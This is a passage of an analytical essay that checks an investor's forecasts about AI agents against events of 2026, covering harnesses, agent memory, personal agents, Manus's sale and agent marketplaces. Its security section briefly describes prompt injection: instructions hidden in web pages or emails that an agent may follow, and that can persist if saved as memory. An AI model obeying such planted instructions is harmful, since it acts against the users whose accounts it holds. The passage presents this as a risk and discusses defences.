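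Dai predicted new ways to build AI, not discoveries made with AI. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The proof is a major result in mathematics, but it isn't evidence for or against Dai's prediction because it doesn't show whether OpenAI had trained the model in a new way.

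The speed of progress bears on what Dai said about existing methods. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, which seems like more than a small step. The scores alone don't show whether developers got there with the methods of 2025, which would mean Dai underestimated those methods, or found something new, as he said they needed to.

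One published example is Qwen-AgentWorld, a world model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in June 2026. Latent Space's *It's Meta-Harness Summer* (2026) describes it as a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and computer terminals. Given a command to list the files in a folder, it generates what the terminal would show. Developers can use it to train agents without running the real software. The team reports that training a model to predict single responses also improved its performance on tasks with many steps. The training method is new, but it still relies on a language model predicting text, so it is at most a small part of the breakthrough Dai had in mind.

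Dai gave no deadline for that breakthrough. He said only that the more optimistic researchers expected a first sign within two years, which would mean by the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. It may also be hard to judge later, because by mid-2026, according to Yopedia, Dai was saying that people meant very different things by "world model".

A week before Dai's episode with Xu came out, the investor Guangmi made a more definite forecast on Zhang's show. According to StationLM, he called online learning, another name for continual learning, the third paradigm of AI, after pre-training and reinforcement learning. With it, models would learn from their exchanges with users and need less data. He compared it to nuclear fusion, which would matter enormously if it worked, implying that online learning may also take a long time.

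The two investors differed more about existing methods. Guangmi was highly confident that these could make models smarter than most office workers, so he saw continual learning as an extension of an approach that already worked. The progress of 2026 fits his view better than Dai's, unless the laboratories quietly changed their methods.

### How a harness works and remembers

When a user gives an agent a goal, the harness sends the model that goal, a list of available tools and any relevant notes. The model outputs a next step, such as searching the web or running a program. The harness carries out the step, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it, for example because the next step needs the user's permission.

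The text grows with every step, but a model can process only a limited amount at once, known as its context window, so the harness has to shorten or drop older material. A May 2026 episode of Koji Yang's podcast, 十字路口Crossing, described this as a core skill in building agents. When the task ends, everything in the window is lost unless the harness saves it.

Suppose a user tells her agent in March that she lives in Shanghai and avoids morning flights, and in June that she has moved to Beijing. The harness picks these facts out of the conversations and saves them as notes, replacing Shanghai with Beijing in June. When she later asks for a trip to Tokyo, the harness finds the two notes and adds them to her request. If it instead added every old conversation, and those came to a million tokens while the notes came to 500, the model would have to process 2,000 times as much text, nearly all of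 it irrelevant.

Several products work roughly like this. According to Latent Space, Engram, from the database company Weaviate, extracts memories in the background, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and limits where each memory applies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Dai discussed in mid-2026, keeps its memory in a file that it reorganizes every day. Dai thought OpenClaw was popular because people could reach it through chat apps they already used, such as WeChat and WhatsApp.

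Notes of this kind don't change the model, and the user can read them, correct them or take them to another model. Continual learning would change the model, so it could add skills as well as facts, but mistakes would be harder to find and remove. In practice the two can look alike, because an agent with good notes also seems to learn from experience. StationLM's summary of Guangmi's episode lists memory systems among the tools for online learning.

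### The personal agents of 2026

Large companies launched personal agents within a year of Dai's prediction. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada a month and a half after launch, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September and on 2 December opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

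These launches show that many people will give an agent access to their accounts. They are weaker evidence for Remember, because an agent can send an email without knowing anything about the sender's past. Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat program Slack fits Remember better. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called it "a coworker that remembers everything and bills by the thought" and warned that a company could become dependent on it because it would hold so much of the company's unwritten knowledge. But in the same June newsletter, Latent Space described memory as the unresolved problem in agents.

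If Dai meant that companies would compete on memory in 2026, he was right. He set no standard for how well a product should know its user, so any stronger version of the prediction is too vague to score.

Muse and Dots are also some evidence against his December view that personal agents would not take over much of people's daily business in 2026. Ten million is only about 1% of ChatGPT's monthly audience, though, and setting up an agent is a much smaller step than relying on it. Dai had also doubted that people would soon shop through ChatGPT. One argument in the recording, probably his, is that placing an order takes little time compared with deciding what to buy, and that an agent has to be careful because some purchases can't be undone. Dots can now place orders, but this doesn't show how often people let them.

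### Measuring agents by the length of their work

In mid-2026 Dai proposed judging agents by how long they can do valuable work. Internet companies usually count daily users, because they earn money from people's attention. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper, introduced the design behind today's language models. Dai played on its title, saying that for agents attention is *not* all you need. A good agent might work for four hours after a two-minute request, so an investor who looked at time spent in the app would rate it below a game.

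The measure works only if it counts the hours a skilled person would need. Otherwise an agent that spends all day on a one-hour job would look better than one that finishes it in ten minutes.

Long tasks are also much harder to complete without a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its errors, it will finish a 20-step task correctly only about 36% of the time, compared with about 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Small improvements in accuracy, or in the ability to notice mistakes, can therefore greatly extend the work an agent can do alone. This supports Dai's measure, because it reflects the reliability he had found missing in December. But somebody still has to decide which work is valuable, a problem he had not solved for Return.

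### Manus and the companies without a model

Dai argued that a company without its own model can build a strong harness. An experiment by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives this some support. A better harness raised the share of programming tasks an AI system completed from 52.8% to 66.5%, according to Longport's *Understanding Harness Engineering in One Article* (2026). That removed about 29% of the failures. But the same article reports that Anthropic had begun to dismantle parts of its older harnesses. If better models need less help, some of what a harness company builds will lose its value with each new model release.

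Dai's own reasons partly favor independent companies and partly count against them. The reluctance to switch that he saw in Claude Code users would protect an independent company too. But the data that a harness collects is worth more to a company like Anthropic, which can use it to train its next model. An independent company must also pay for the model it uses. Manus charged a fixed fee plus a usage fee. Dai said this protected its profit margin but discouraged some use, and that the company had long debated internally whether to change it.

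Manus, made by the Chinese company Butterfly Effect, is the best test of his case. *How Will AI Agents Transform Everyday Work and Life?* (Du, 2025) credits it with bringing AI agents to wide public attention soon after DeepSeek's success. Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, about 20 times the $100 million in annualized revenue that Xu had mentioned. So Butterfly Effect had built a product that both customers and Meta wanted, without having a leading model of its own.

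The sale is less encouraging about such a company's chances of staying independent. Manus sold itself to a company with its own models and far more money. It may not have had to sell, since $2 billion is attractive to founders and early investors even when a business is doing well.

China's government then forced Meta to unwind the purchase, The Information reported in June 2026. Manus's revenue was rising sharply at the time, and its original investors were moving to reverse the deal. Whether ZhenFund took part is unconfirmed. If the reversal went through, Manus became an independent agent company again, so whether it will succeed in the long term is still unknown.

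Dai had told Xu that Chinese founders could compete abroad as long as the wider environment did not change fundamentally. He mentioned geopolitics mainly as an obstacle to selling to large American companies. Manus's trouble came from Beijing and affected the sale of the company itself. That matters to venture investors, who usually get their money back only when a company goes public or is sold.

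### Agents that hire other agents

Dai expects agents to become different from one another as they collect their owners' knowledge, skills and preferences, and they could then trade. In his example, his agent pays Zhang's agent about 10,000 yuan to help prepare an interview, of which 1,000 covers the tokens and 9,000 is for knowledge that nobody else has.

If his own agent would also use 1,000 yuan of tokens to prepare the interview, the deal makes sense only if Zhang's knowledge adds at least 9,000 yuan of value to the result. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the bill would fall only to 9,100 yuan. Most of the money therefore goes to the person with rare knowledge rather than to the companies that sell tokens.

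If Zhang's agent explains her whole method, Dai's agent can store it in memory and never pay again, or sell it to others for less. She would do better to sell a finished plan for one guest, which is of little use for the next interview. Dai would also need a way to judge the plan before paying, perhaps from Zhang's reputation or earlier customers' reviews.

Parts of such a market already exist. Dai mentioned a creator called Guizhang, who uses his agent to sell his skill at making presentations. ChainCatcher describes shared technical standards, MCP and A2A, that let agents from different companies work together. A startup called Bonjour wants to build a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) marketplace for agents, according to KrASIA's *Inside Bonjour, a Chinese startup creating the “Upwork of the agent era”*, but for now people carry out the tasks on Bonjour. Dai expects agents to use websites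 and apps made for humans at first, and later to trade with each other in a digital world built for them. He gave no date, so it is also too early to judge this prediction.

### Security, jobs and responsibility

An agent such as OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and can read files and calendars. Dai said the security concerns this raises made big companies cautious, leaving an opening for startups, which can "move fast and break things". The opening was short, as Meta and OpenAI were both offering personal agents by December, and OpenAI's could send email and spend money.

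Agents carry security risks whoever builds them. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. If the harness saves those instructions as a memory, they could affect later tasks too. Anthropic gives its Slack agent its own login, so a company can trace what the agent did and withdraw its access. The software engineer Kenton Varda argued that setting permissions for each agent won't work at scale, and that an agent should get only the access a particular task requires. Dai counts guardrails as part of a harness, but a fast-moving startup may be tempted to put them off.

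Dai expects AI to create new jobs, as the Industrial Revolution did, but thinks the change will come faster this time. He said society would have to deal with unemployment through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or redistributive taxes. Yopedia gives no amount, date or estimate of how many people would lose their jobs, so the prediction can't be scored. Still, an investor in companies that automate office work has little to gain from predicting that they will put people out of work.

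He also thinks people will keep jobs that require someone to take responsibility. AI can write more investment reports, but a person still has to make the decision and bear the loss. In December he had been less certain, and wondered whether organizations might one day hold people less responsible for work that AI had done. Even if he is right, responsibility protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because one partner can answer for an investment no matter how many analysts prepared it.

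He advises people to use AI to carry out tasks but not to understand things for them, so he prepares some books without AI summaries. He also recommends work that requires trust or real originality, because he thinks AI is good at problems that resemble its training data and weak at creating what nobody has seen before. In mid-2026, his examples of work that remained human were original jokes and new mathematical theories. A few months later, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof contained a completely new construction. A new construction is less than a new theory, but it makes mathematics look like a less secure example than it did when he chose it.
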